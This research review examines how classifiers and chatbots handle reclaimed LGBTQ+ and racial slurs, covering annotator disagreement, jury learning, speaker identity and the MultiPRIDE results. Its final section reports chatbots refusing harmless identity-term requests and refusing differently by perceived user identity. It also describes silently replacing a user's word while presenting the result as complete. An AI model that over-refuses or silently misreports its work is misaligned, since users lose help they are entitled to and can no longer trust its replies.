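Six or nine people cannot represent a community, and Chance and colleagues don't claim that they do. People in AI research networks have more in common than the general public, including an unusual familiarity with content moderation, so a broader sample might disagree more. But the annotators' lack of training, the limited context and the instructions inviting personal answers probably increased disagreement. Different people labelled each word, so some of the differences between words may be differences between annotators.

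The study also had no out-group annotators, so it can't show that outsiders' labels would be just as good as members' labels. It does show that labels from a few members don't represent the whole community's view.

*Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) found much more agreement on QueerReclaimLex, its dataset of LGBTQ+ slurs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80 for in-group authors and 0.60 for out-group authors. Cohen's kappa also corrects for chance, so the different measure alone probably explains little of the gap.

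Dorn and colleagues used posts that were easier to judge. They started with tweets by people with non-binary pronouns in their biographies, picked out 109 that seemed to use slurs without contempt, and then swapped other slurs into the same sentences. Chance and colleagues included many abusive posts, as well as posts by people they knew nothing about.

Dorn and colleagues also gave their annotators an easier question, with a written definition of harm that had 11 criteria, nine of which apply only to out-group authors. Under this definition, an in-group author who uses a slur pejoratively, or stereotypes a minority, has not necessarily written a harmful post. Annotators who follow it have little to disagree about when the author is in-group. Chance and colleagues asked people what they themselves wanted a model to report, which leaves much more room for disagreement.

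Only two people labelled each item in QueerReclaimLex, and Dorn and colleagues removed 88 items on which one saw definite harm and the other saw none. They don't make clear whether they calculated agreement before or after removing these items. Their kappa of 0.80 is also surprisingly high, because they report that annotators gave the same score 83% of the time, which with three possible scores would normally produce a kappa below 0.75. They may have used a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses.

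A platform could probably get consistent labels by writing a strict definition, but whoever wrote it would have settled the question that divides the community, before any member saw a post.

### Keeping the spread of answers

One response is to record how annotators' answers are split instead of reducing them to a single label. Suppose ten people label the Pride organiser's post, "The queers have taken over the park again." Five of the seven straight annotators want it removed, as does one of the three queer annotators. A majority vote would remove the post by six to four. A soft label instead records that 60% of the annotators wanted it removed, and a developer can train a model to predict such percentages for new posts.

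*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition for systems that learn from disagreement. Teams predicted either the spread of labels for each item, called a soft label, or the label each annotator chose. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) had language models predict individual annotators' labels from examples of their earlier ones, and found that combining these predictions gave competitive soft labels.

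MultiPRIDE, the shared task on reclaimed LGBTQ+ slurs, still gives each tweet one label. *Challenger at MultiPRIDE* (2026) reproduces an English tweet whose author claims to use a slur for trans people only "in reference to working on my cars", presumably as short for "transmission", and adds that trans people are too fabulous for abbreviations. There is no biography to show who wrote it. The dataset labels the tweet as reclaimed, but a trans reader could easily call it a discussion of the slur, or a joke at her expense, and a single label cannot record that disagreement.

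A platform that uses soft labels still has to decide whether 60% is enough to remove a post, and that percentage depends on who the annotators were. If seven of the ten had been queer and three straight, with each group answering in the same proportions as before, the figure would have been about 45%.

The platform could send disputed posts to human reviewers instead. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) tests ways to find these posts, which it defines as the quarter that annotators disagreed on most. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) warns that a model can be confident about posts that people disagree on, so sending only the posts it is least sure about could miss disputed ones. For example, a model that has learned to treat a slur as abuse may be very confident about a reclaimed use, and no reviewer would see it. A reviewer who does receive a disputed post still has to choose one answer,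 as each of the ten annotators did.

### Choosing whose answers count

Jury learning lets a classifier's operator choose whose judgments count. Gordon and colleagues trained a model on 107,620 comments to predict how each annotator would rate a new one. The model combines what it has learned about the comment, the annotator and the annotator's groups. The operator specifies the makeup of a jury, such as six women and six men. The system draws 100 juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings within each, and takes the median of those averages as the verdict.

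In the park example, a jury drawn only from the queer annotators would leave the post up, because two of the three wanted to keep it. The operator can also change the jury by topic, adding Black jurors for posts about racism or LGBTQ+ jurors for posts about gay rights.

The results support the claim that people who share an identity can disagree. On a scale from 0 to 4, a standard model's predictions differed from an annotator's actual rating by 0.90 on average. Adding information about the annotator's groups reduced the error to 0.81, and adding information about the individual as well reduced it to 0.61. Researchers still disagree about how much group membership explains annotators' ratings. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) found that combinations of traits helped substantially on data where an earlier study, which looked at one trait at a time,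 had found no benefit. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of this research, cautions against assuming that a person's group predicts their labels.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to each design a jury, and analysed 16 of the results. The share of non-white jurors was 2.9 times as high as in the training data, and the share of non-binary jurors was 31.5 times as high. On average, these juries reversed 13.6% of a standard classifier's decisions, and annotators had disagreed more about the comments involved than about the others. The researchers did not report results for reclaimed slurs, and the reversals were not necessarily improvements.

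Newer systems mostly improve the predictions of what each juror would say, but better predictions don't determine who should be on the jury. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) presents a system that matches or beats jury learning and trains about twice as fast. *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) also accounts for which group a comment targets. That could help with slurs, since being gay probably affects how someone reads the f-slur more than how they read an insult about football.

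That choice depends on why the platform is consulting people. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes treating annotators' judgments as evidence about the right answer from giving annotators the authority to decide it, and places jury learning in the second category. If community members' judgments are evidence, disagreement is a reason to ask more people or show them more context. If members have authority, the platform needs to specify who can vote and how many votes it takes to remove a post. For the f-slur, it would have to decide whether trans people belong on the jury, including those who, like the interviewee, think the word belongs to other people.

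A jury can still outvote a minority of its own members. The queer annotator who wanted the organiser's post removed loses to the other two, just as those two lost to the straight majority before. Gordon and colleagues designed the system to show operators how jurors differ, but they accept that it must still give one verdict. They also warn that operators could pick jurors who share their own prejudices, or blame the jury for the company's own decisions. They recommend publishing the jury's composition, and note that collecting details such as annotators' sexual orientation puts their privacy at risk.

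Jury learning changes whose judgment the classifier imitates, but it doesn't tell the jurors who wrote the post. A jury of only queer people would give the organiser and her hostile neighbour the same verdict. To separate them, a developer would need each juror's answer for both kinds of author and a way to know which kind wrote the post. Chance and colleagues collected answers of this sort.

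## What a system gains from knowing who is speaking

Researchers can estimate how many of a system's mistakes come from not knowing who wrote a post by having people judge the same post twice, once assuming the author belongs to the group and once assuming the author does not.

### Averaging over possible speakers

A system that sees only the words of a post can do no better than average over the people who might have written them:

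P(harm | text) = Σ P(harm | text, speaker) × P(speaker | text)

The left-hand side is the probability that a post with these words is harmful. To work it out, the system takes each kind of speaker in turn, multiplies how likely the post is to be harmful from that speaker by how likely that speaker is to have written it, and adds up the results. (Σ means "the sum of".)

The post about the park is an extreme case. It is harmless if the Pride organiser wrote it and harmful if her neighbour did, so if they are equally likely to be the author, the formula gives 0 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The system can then do no better than chance, but it could be right every time if it knew who wrote the post. Most posts are less extreme, because insiders can also be abusive and outsiders can mention a slur harmlessly.

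In QueerReclaimLex, a dataset of LGBTQ+ slurs by Dorn and colleagues, annotators called 15.5% of posts harmful when they assumed the author was in-group and 82.4% when they assumed the author was out-group. If a platform receives 100 posts like these, half from each group, and nothing in the wording suggests who wrote which, every post has a 49% probability of harm (0.155 × 0.5 + 0.824 × 0.5). The platform makes the fewest errors by leaving them all up, and about 49 of its decisions are still wrong.

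If the platform knows each author's group, it can leave up the 50 in-group posts and remove the other 50. It would then make about 17 wrong decisions, because about eight of the in-group posts are harmful and about nine of the others are harmless.

In practice, the platform would probably have to rely on what authors declare about themselves. Some outsiders might claim to be members to keep their posts up, and some members might prefer not to say. The last two rows of the table use hypothetical shares of each.

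| What the platform knows | What it removes | Wrong decisions per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the author | Nothing | 49 |
| Every author's group | All posts by outsiders | 17 |
| Declarations, with a fifth of outsiders falsely claiming membership | All posts by people who don't claim membership | 23 |
| The same, with half of the members also staying silent | All posts by people who don't claim membership | 40 |

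Under these assumptions, members' silence causes more wrong decisions than outsiders' lies. If half of the members stayed silent and no outsider lied, 34 decisions would be wrong. If every member declared their identity and a fifth of outsiders lied, 23 would be wrong. In the last row, the platform removes 21 of the 42 harmless in-group posts, all from members who did not disclose their identity. Some people cannot disclose it safely.

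The gain also depends on how many of the authors are insiders. If outsiders wrote 90 of the 100 posts, a platform that knew nothing about the authors would remove all 100 and make 24 mistakes, only seven more than a platform that knew every author's group. But those mistakes would include removing every harmless post by an insider. A small improvement in the overall error rate can therefore make a large difference to insiders.

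### Where the two rates come from

Dorn and colleagues built QueerReclaimLex from 109 tweets that seemed harmless but that Detoxify rated as highly toxic. They chose these from a collection of three million, replaced the slur in each with a blank, and filled the blank with each of eight words: "queer", "dyke", "sissy", "femboy", "transvestite", the f-slur and two slurs for trans women. Six gender-queer people from the network Queer in AI labelled the results.

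This method isolates the effect of the speaker well, because it changes the supposed author but keeps the words the same. But it probably exaggerates how much a platform would gain. Non-binary people wrote the original tweets, so the 82.4% describes outsiders who write exactly what insiders wrote. Real outsiders often write different things, and a system could already infer something about who they are from their wording. The researchers' definition of harm is also much stricter on outsiders, which widens the difference between the two rates.

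The annotators considered how a post used the slur as well as the author's group. They were more likely to call an in-group post harmful if the author applied the slur to somebody else or to a whole group, but never did so if the author was recalling a time someone had used it. They were less likely to call an outsider's post harmful if it quoted the slur, discussed it or objected to somebody else's use of it. A platform that looked only at group membership would get many of these cases wrong, which helps explain why the platform in the example still makes 17 mistakes when it knows every author's group.

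The answers that Chance and colleagues collected suggest a much smaller gain than the 32 percentage points for QueerReclaimLex. With an even mix of authors, a platform that followed the majority of these answers about the n-word would go against 39% of them if it didn't know the author's group and 35% if it did. The gain is about six points each for the f-slur and the b-word.

The two calculations are not fully comparable because Chance and colleagues' figures count individual answers, and so include disagreements between annotators that no information about the author would settle. The posts they studied also included more abuse, which people may want removed whoever wrote it. On a real platform, the gain could fall anywhere between the two estimates, or outside them if the mix of authors is very uneven.

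### Telling a model who wrote the post

A system can have information about the speaker and still use it badly. Dorn and colleagues tested this with five models. The classifiers Perspective and Detoxify received only the post. The other three, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Meta's LLaMA 2 and Mistral AI's Mistral 7B, were language models that follow written instructions.

The researchers gave the language models three prompts. The basic prompt explained the task and defined harm but did not mention the author. The identity prompt added a sentence saying whether an in-group or out-group member had written the post. The third prompt also included four worked examples, each with an author, a post, a score and the reasoning behind it. In one, a trans person describes a customer who refused to pay for her coffee because a "transvestite" was serving her, and the reasoning given is that it is not harmful for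 a trans person to talk about being called a slur.

The paper's main result is on 464 posts where both annotators judged from the wording that the author belonged to the group the slur targets. One contains the phrase "some of us are actually really dumb", where "us" refers to that group. On these posts, no model scored above 0.24 on F1, which combines precision and recall, with any prompt.

That score makes the models look worse than they were. Every recall figure for these posts is close to a whole number of fifteenths, such as 0.87 (13/15) or 0.73 (11/15), which suggests that only about 15 of the 464 posts were harmful. When harmful posts are this rare, even a few false positives sharply lower precision. For example, a model that caught 90% of the harmful posts and wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless ones would have a precision of about 38% and an F1 of 0.53.

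The false positive rate, the share of harmless posts that a model flags, does not depend on how rare harmful posts are. Dorn and colleagues don't report it, but it can be calculated from their figures. With the basic prompt, LLaMA 2 caught 13 of the 15 harmful posts with a precision of 0.06, so it must have flagged about 217 posts. About 204 of those were harmless, which is 45% of the 449 harmless posts. When the prompt included the author's identity and the worked examples, the model caught 11 harmful posts with a precision of 0.14, so it flagged about 79 posts. About 68 of those were harmless, which lowers the false positive rate to 15%.

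The next table gives the derived rates for all five models. Dorn and colleagues rounded precision to two decimal places, so the highest rates could be off by several percentage points. GPT-3.5 has a range in the last column because its reported precision and F1 are inconsistent with each other.

| Model | Basic prompt | Identity stated | Identity and worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | 48% | – | – |
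| Perspective | 18% | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 59% | 36% | 15–22% |
| LLaMA 2 | 45% | 45% | 15% |
| Mistral | 28% | 11% | 5% |

Stating the author's identity made no difference to LLaMA 2 until the researchers added worked examples. It helped GPT-3.5 and Mistral even without the examples, although Mistral then caught only six of the 15 harmful posts, down from 11. Dorn and colleagues did not test the examples without the author's identity, so it is unclear how much of the final improvement came from the identity information and how much from the examples of how to apply the definition of harm.

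The derived false positive rates suggest that language models are less likely to flag harmless posts when the wording implies an in-group author. With the basic prompt, LLaMA 2 wrongly flagged about 70% of all the harmless posts that annotators judged with an in-group author in mind, but 45% of those whose wording implied such an author. GPT-3.5 and Mistral show the same pattern. The paper concludes instead that models are particularly likely to mislabel harmless posts with clear signs of in-group authorship, and the F1 scores are indeed lowest for those posts. Words such as "us" apparently did reduce false positives, but not nearly enough.

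Posts by out-group authors present the opposite problem, because the scores look too good. LLaMA 2 reached an F1 of 0.81 with the worked examples, but annotators called 82.4% of these posts harmful, so a system that flagged them all would score 0.90. LLaMA 2's precision was also 0.81, about the same as flagging these posts at random. It seems to have learned that outsiders who use slurs are usually doing harm, but not to recognise exceptions, such as someone quoting an insult to condemn it.

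In the earlier example of 100 posts with an even mix of authors, these results imply that LLaMA 2 would make about 55 wrong decisions with the basic prompt and about 26 when given the author's identity and worked examples. That is a large improvement, but a platform would make only 17 mistakes if it left up every post from insiders and removed every post from outsiders without reading any of them.

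More context made the models less dependent on particular words. Dorn and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in harm scores the choice of slur could explain. It was at most 5% for the annotators and at least 19% for the language models with the basic prompt. The models' figure fell when the researchers added the author's identity, and fell again when they added the examples.

### Newer language models

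All five models are now old, and a current model might use the same information much better. No one seems to have published a test that gives a 2026 frontier model the same posts under both kinds of author.

Among tests of reclaimed slurs in English, the audit by Chance and Chang comes closest. It includes GPT-4o, one of the systems that did better with a longer prompt defining reclaimed and derogatory use. In those systems, the longer prompt raised F1 for finding reclaimed posts by 0.11 to 0.27. But a system that called every post reclaimed would be right about 59% of the time. GPT-4o was the only general-purpose model to beat this figure, and only with the longer prompt.

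One reason the definitions did not help more may be that models can repeat a rule about who is speaking without applying it correctly. With the longer prompt, models used its vocabulary to explain whichever label they chose. The word "reclamatory", which appears only in that prompt, became the most distinctive term in their explanations of why posts with the n-word were derogatory.

Chance and Chang did not compare in-group and out-group authors, so their audit doesn't show how much GPT-4o would gain from knowing which group a post's author belongs to. That comparison would be easy to run because both QueerReclaimLex and Chance and colleagues' dataset already have labels for both kinds of author. Researchers would learn the most by reporting false positives for each group separately and including posts by outsiders who quote or condemn slurs.

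### Whether biographies help

Platforms rarely have reliable information about a user's identity, but many have a biography the user wrote. The MultiPRIDE competition tested whether these biographies help systems recognise reclaimed LGBTQ+ slurs (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026, *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026*). Nineteen teams took part. They submitted 61 runs to a text-only task and fewer to a second task that added biographies to the Italian and Spanish data; the English data had no biographies.

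The dataset contains 4,983 posts from 2020 to 2022, nearly all from areas where people were discussing LGBTQ+ topics. Five of the 165 annotators labelled each post, and the majority decided whether it counted as reclaimed. The organisers tried to balance the annotators by gender and by whether they identified as LGBTQ+. The table shows the share of reclaimed posts, the annotators' agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) and the best scores.

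| Language | Posts | Reclaimed | Agreement | Best score, text only | Best score, with biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1,811 | 19% | 0.60 | 0.898 | 0.902 |
| Spanish | 1,461 | 15% | 0.30 | 0.778 | 0.738 |
| English | 1,711 | 9% | 0.16 | 0.642 | – |

Each score is the average of two F1 values, one for reclaimed posts and one for all the others, so a system cannot do well by ignoring the rare category. A system that labelled every English post "not reclaimed" would still score about 0.48, while the best English system scored 0.642. That system found only 22 of the 59 reclaimed posts in the test set and mislabelled 45 other posts as reclaimed.

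Biographies did not help much. Ferrando and colleagues list 24 cases in which a team, or the organisers' baseline, has a score both with and without them. The score rose with biographies in nine cases and fell in 15. Most of the changes were small; the largest rise was 0.034 and the largest fall was 0.155. The organisers had expected an improvement, partly because reclamation depends heavily on who is writing and partly because contextual information had helped considerably in an earlier competition on detecting people's opinions.

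This is weak evidence against the value of knowing the speaker, because a biography often doesn't show whether the speaker belongs to the group the slur targets. Tedeschini and Fasulo reproduce a Spanish tweet from the dataset whose author says they woke up even more of a "marica", a slur for gay men, than usual. The annotators counted it as reclaimed, but the biography says only that the author is an architect and names a city in Colombia. Another author's biography is far more useful, because she writes that people call her a feminist, a red and a "bollera", a Spanish slur for lesbians.

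Several teams blamed their falling scores on uninformative biographies, and one gave "Music lover" and "Madrid" as typical examples. Most teams joined the biography to the tweet, so their systems had to find a few useful words in a longer text. They also had few examples to learn from, with 207 reclaimed posts in the Italian training data and 133 in the Spanish. A team that trained a small language model from scratch found that it also had trouble with the emojis in biographies. About a third of the biographies contained at least one character missing from the model's vocabulary, compared with a tenth of the tweets. This matters because a rainbow flag may be the only clue to an author's identity.

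Biographies also had less to add because of how the organisers collected the posts. To find enough reclaimed slurs, they searched for posts that contained a term from their list along with words such as "pride", "rainbow" and "queer". Many of the posts therefore hint at the author's attitude. For these posts, P(speaker | text) in the averaging formula is already well away from 50%, so further information about the speaker changes the answer less. Biographies might have been most useful in English, where annotators agreed least and systems scored worst, but the English posts had none.

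### How far word counts can go

The strongest evidence that the Italian posts could be classified from their text alone comes from a very simple system. *MilaNLP at MultiPRIDE* (Crescenzi, Muti and Nozza, 2026) used logistic regression, the method behind the invented classifier that gave "dyke" a weight of +5. The system counts words, pairs of words and short sequences of letters, gives more importance to those that are rare in the dataset, and learns a weight for each. It scored 0.896 on the text-only Italian task, just behind the winner's 0.898 and ahead of many larger neural networks.

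The method works because some words appeared almost exclusively in one category. "Forcio" and its variants, which swap two letters of an Italian equivalent of the f-slur, occurred 61 times in the test set, always in reclaimed posts. "Trans" appeared in 451 posts that were not reclaimed and only five that were. A system can classify most of these posts correctly without information about the speaker, but it could fail badly if hostile users adopted the altered spelling.

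The MultiPRIDE dataset includes the ordinary identity term "trans", so its "not reclaimed" label does not mean that a post is hateful. One post with that label says that trans people are human beings and not an ideology. A high score on MultiPRIDE therefore doesn't show that a system can distinguish reclaimed slurs from abuse, since part of the task is to distinguish them from civil discussion that contains no slur. A platform that removed everything labelled "not reclaimed" would delete many posts that support trans people.

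Adding biographies lowered the system's score to 0.883 on the official test. During development, Crescenzi and colleagues repeatedly trained the system on most of their data and tested it on the rest, and biographies raised its average score from 0.885 to 0.904. On a separate set of 218 posts, biographies lowered the score from 0.957 to 0.902. These changes are about as large as most of the differences between teams in the competition, so a rise or fall of one or two hundredths is weak evidence of a real difference.

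The researchers also read 20 tweets that their text-only system had misclassified. Five quoted a slur to criticise or mock people who use it, and another five used one in an angry or ironic exchange. Four were replies that only made sense with the rest of the conversation. In three, the author clearly applied a reclaimed word to themselves or their community, but without the positive language that the system had learned to associate with reclaimed use. Information about the author might have helped with some of these tweets, but the earlier messages would have helped more with the replies. In the self-descriptions, the author had already said who they were, and the system failed to use that information.

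Large language models did not dominate the competition, though most of those that teams tried were small. *I2C At MultiPRIDE* (Vázquez-Ramos, Mata-Vázquez and Pachón-Álvarez, 2026) compared two text-only approaches. One was to train small generative models to answer a written instruction, and the other was to train XLM-RoBERTa, an older multilingual model that can only classify text. XLM-RoBERTa did better in all three languages, scoring 0.844 against 0.620 in Italian. The generative models' Spanish and English scores were little better than those of a system that never labels anything as reclaimed.

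The newest model in the competition, Claude 4.5 Haiku, is one of Anthropic's smaller models and has since been overtaken. The Avahi team gave it information about reclaimed terms along with each post, and won the English task. Biographies raised its Italian score by 0.013 and lowered its Spanish score by 0.011, so it gained no more from them than the other systems did. Using the text alone in Spanish, it found 80 of the 88 reclaimed posts but also mislabeled 116 other posts as reclaimed. The older models tended to make the opposite error, treating every slur as an attack. Haiku's error may be preferable for people who use reclaimed slurs, but it could leave a good deal of abuse on a platform.

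### Guessing who belongs to the group

Tedeschini and Fasulo's entry, AIWizards, inferred the author's identity in a separate step. The researchers did not know which authors were LGBTQ+, so they used a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to judge whether each tweet and biography suggested membership of the community or solidarity with it. The model gave a positive label to about 40% of the Italian authors and 41% of the Spanish ones. The researchers then trained a smaller model to reproduce these labels and combined it with a model they had trained to recognise reclaimed slurs. The combined system learned how much weight to give each model for each post.

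The added step brought no improvement. In the team's own tests, the system averaged 0.88 in Italian and 0.64 in Spanish, compared with 0.90 and 0.67 for a simpler model that read the same tweets and biographies. Tedeschini and Fasulo call the results statistically equivalent because the differences were not significant. But with only five runs of each system, the tests could easily have missed a small loss or gain. On the official test, AIWizards scored 0.856 in Italian, below the organisers' baseline of 0.898, and almost exactly matched the baseline in Spanish.

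This is not very surprising, because the guess about the author came from the same tweet and biography that the simpler model already had. It gave the system no new facts about the speaker. At best, it could help the system use facts it might otherwise miss. Testing whether knowing the author's identity helps would require information from another source, such as a confidential survey of the people who wrote the tweets, and collecting it would raise privacy problems.

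The smaller model agreed with DeepSeek's answers 75% of the time in Italian and 79% in Spanish. Always answering "not affiliated" would have agreed about 60% of the time. But nobody checked how often DeepSeek's guesses were right. DeepSeek also counted solidarity as affiliation, so a straight ally could qualify. And because it read the tweet as well as the biography, it may have inferred that some authors were LGBTQ+ from how they used the slur. In those cases, the system would interpret the slur to guess the author's identity, then use that guess to interpret the slur.

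If a platform could guess authors' real membership with 75% to 79% accuracy, and equally well for both groups, which is a generous assumption, it would make 31 to 33 wrong decisions in the example with 100 QueerReclaimLex posts. That is about halfway between the 49 it would make knowing no author's group and the 17 it would make knowing every author's. Guessing is also better than relying on declarations when half of the members stay silent and a fifth of outsiders lie (40 wrong decisions), but worse than relying on them when every member declares (23). Guessing covers people who say nothing about themselves, and for that reason it could expose them. Tedeschini and Fasulo say that their model is not meant to identify anyone's sexuality or gender.

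A model that infers identity from pronouns, flags and familiar phrases may not be equally accurate for everyone, because it will recognise people who present themselves in the usual way more easily than those who don't. It could classify an older lesbian as an outsider if she writes nothing about herself in her biography and uses "dyke" as she did with friends in the 1970s. Anyone who knows which signals the model uses could also copy them, so an inferred identity is not necessarily harder to fake than a declared one.

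Knowing that an author is LGBTQ+ may not be enough to tell whether they are in-group for a particular slur. The trans interviewee, for example, counted themselves as out-group for the f-slur. Four of the six people who labelled QueerReclaimLex said which of its slurs they identified with. All four chose "queer", but only two chose "dyke", two chose the f-slur and one chose a slur for trans women.

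A speaker can also be an insider for one slur in a post and an outsider for another, as when a straight Black woman uses the n-word and the f-slur in the same sentence. Of the 300 posts that Chance and colleagues studied, 25 contained more than one of the three slurs. The formula can handle such posts if it treats each combination of groups as a separate kind of speaker, but a platform would then need to know both the woman's race and her sexuality to judge her post.

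## How chatbots treat reclaimed slurs in requests and replies

Unlike a filter that scores finished posts, a chatbot can ask users about themselves, but it cannot check their answers. It also has to write a reply, so it may use the slur itself.

### Three kinds of request

Sometimes a slur in a request has no bearing on the answer. A woman writes, "My dyke book club has read all of Sarah Waters. What should we try next?" A good answer is a list of novels and needn't contain the word. If the chatbot refuses, she goes without the list because of what she calls her club. Wrongly complying would do little harm, since a hostile man who invented such a club would get only reading suggestions. He would be more dangerous if he asked where the local dykes drink, but the danger would come from the information he wanted, and he could ask the same question about "lesbians".

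In other requests, the user wants text that contains the slur. A user might ask for a birthday toast for a friend who proudly calls herself an old dyke, or an archivist might ask for a transcript or Spanish translation of an interview with a member of Dykes on Bikes. Without the word, the toast loses its joke and the transcript is inaccurate. But a man who wanted to embarrass a lesbian colleague could request the same toast and read it out at her party.

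A user can also ask the chatbot to call her by the slur: "Be my gym coach, and call me a big strong dyke whenever I finish a set." A chatbot that refuses is in effect correcting how she describes herself. Complying with an insincere request, though, can hurt people outside the conversation. A white teenager could say he is Black, get the chatbot to call him the n-word, and post a screenshot. Even a sincere request can go wrong if the chatbot saves the nickname and uses it later while the user's boss is looking at her screen.

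### Where a refusal can start

A request such as "Write a toast for my friend Jo, who proudly calls herself an old dyke" can fail at three points. The first is the input filter, a classifier that a company may run to check requests and block some of them before they reach the chatbot.

The chatbot itself may refuse because of its training. Developers commonly train chatbots on people's judgments of good and bad replies. If most training examples that contain slurs call for a refusal, the chatbot can learn to refuse whenever a slur appears.

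Finally, an output filter may block the finished toast. If it checks the toast without the request, it may be stricter than the input filter, because "Let's hear it for the oldest dyke in Leeds" sounds worse if you don't know that Jo talks this way. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (Li, Chen and Saphra, 2024) points out that outsiders usually can't tell which part of a commercial chatbot caused a refusal.

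WildGuard, the filter that flagged every reclaimed post in the audit by Chance and Chang, can check whether a request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. It outputs a yes or no for each but doesn't name a category of harm, so a developer who saw it block the toast would have to guess that "dyke" was the reason.

Using several filters can block more harmless requests or repeatedly block the same people. Suppose each of the three stages wrongly stops 5% of harmless requests. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%, of those requests get through. If all three react to the same words, their mistakes overlap and 95% get through, but the other 5% would be stopped at every stage unless the people making them stop using the word.

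A refusal can also be partial. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) uses this label for replies that do the task but add a disclaimer or ethical considerations, so a toast with a warning about offensive language would count. A chatbot might also change "dyke" to "lesbian" without saying so. A test that only looks for phrases such as "I'm sorry" would record that substitution as a success.

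### What developers say they want

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. It ranks instructions by authority: root rules, which nobody can override, then OpenAI's system-level rules, developers' instructions, users' instructions, and guidelines, which give way to context. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing. If slurs were only a matter of style, a woman's affectionate description of Jo could override a guideline in the same way.

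However, OpenAI has treated hatred as more than a matter of style. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the rules of the February 2025 version, including "Avoid hateful content directed at protected groups." This was a platform rule, so it outranked users' instructions. The toast doesn't break it on any natural reading, because the toast is neither hateful nor directed at a group. A model that refused the toast because of one word would be stricter than the rule requires.

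The same version allowed models to transform some kinds of content they could not freely create, including sensitive personal data. The reasoning behind that exception also supports fulfilling the archivist's request, although the exception was not about slurs, because the archivist already has the interview and only wants it in another form.

The *Model Spec* is less help in establishing who is speaking. The application labels each message with a role, which separates the developer's words from the user's but doesn't indicate the speaker's race or sexuality. When a business builds a product on the model, the model may not even have information on whether there is a separate user. The business could say that its app is for lesbian book clubs, and the model should normally follow instructions that reflect this.

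OpenAI also wants models to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. For the toast, "Does Jo call herself that in front of these guests?" would be more useful than "Are you a lesbian?" because it is about the person the word could hurt and doesn't require the user to reveal anything about herself. The user could still lie in answer to either question.

The request for a gym coach also raises the question of how far personalisation can go. In OpenAI's own consumer products, it should never override anything above a guideline. A saved preference for being called a dyke could therefore change the model's usual tone, but it could not override a higher rule if one applied. OpenAI updated the *Model Spec* in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The changes described there cover teenagers, false premises and the model's account of its own abilities, among other things, but not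 slurs.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says the company's model, Claude, should be "exceptionally helpful while also being honest, thoughtful, and caring about the world". According to a passage that thezvi quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short. It doesn't have to give its reasons for declining, but it should act as a "transparent conscientious objector". If a user asked for a toast containing the word "dyke", Claude would violate this principle by substituting "lesbian" and presenting the result as its best attempt. It could openly offer a version without the word.

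Besides the constitution, Anthropic may give Claude instructions on specific subjects, such as medical advice. OpenAI has separate usage policies for the people who use its products. These policies matter here because much of the harm would happen after the chat, as when the man reads the toast at his colleague's party.

These principles leave open how much weight a chatbot should give to an unverified "I'm a lesbian." They also describe what the companies are aiming for, so only tests can show what the models do. OpenAI calls its document partly "a target for where we want model behavior to go" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), and Anthropic accepts that Claude may not always live up to its constitution.

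### Refusals set off by identity terms

No published experiment seems to isolate reclaimed slurs in requests to current chatbots. The closest evidence comes from tests with ordinary identity terms such as "Jewish" and "Latino". These terms should be easier for a chatbot to handle because it doesn't have to determine whether the word is an insult.

Models still make mistakes with identity terms. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) collected more than seven million replies from 21 models that anyone can download. Two of those models judged whether each reply was a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe one. In one prompt, the speaker said they loved their people and were proud to be Jewish. Meta's Llama-3-8B declined to provide a response that might seem discriminatory or offensive, although the prompt contained no slur and didn't ask for anything.

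A later version, Llama-3.1-8B, refused 16.3% of harmless prompts about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latinos. Its overall refusal rate for harmless prompts was 8.6% on ToxiGen, a collection of statements about demographic groups. Many reclaimed slurs appear in declarations of pride, so a model that refuses "proud to be Jewish" is unlikely to handle "proud to be a dyke" reliably.

Across the 21 models, how often a model refused harmless prompts was almost uncorrelated with how often it gave unsafe answers to harmful ones (r = −0.03), which suggests that such refusals are not necessary for blocking abuse. The table shows four models' results on harmful prompts and on OR-Bench, a set of prompts designed to look riskier than they are.

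| Model | Refused harmless prompts | Answered harmful prompts unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Qwen made few errors of either kind, while Airavata made many of both. Qwen's result is encouraging, but reclaimed slurs may force more of a trade-off between the two kinds of error than most sensitive subjects do, because the wording alone doesn't always show whether a use is hostile. The models in the table are also small and no longer new.

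### What happens when users say who they are

Users could avoid some wrong refusals by stating their identity if doing so made chatbots more willing to help with reclaimed slurs. Experiments on other topics show that stating an identity can change a chatbot's behaviour, but not always in the user's favour.

Li and colleagues sent GPT-3.5, then the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, more than 225,000 requests. Each conversation began with a short biography that indicated the user's politics, age, gender, ethnicity or favourite American football team. GPT-3.5 refused 44% of requests for conservative arguments when the user seemed conservative and 76% when the user seemed liberal. It refused 68% of requests for liberal arguments when the user seemed conservative and 40% when the user seemed liberal. It also refused requests for dangerous or illegal information more often from users described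 as women than from those described as men, and more often from users described as Asian-American than from those of other ethnicities.

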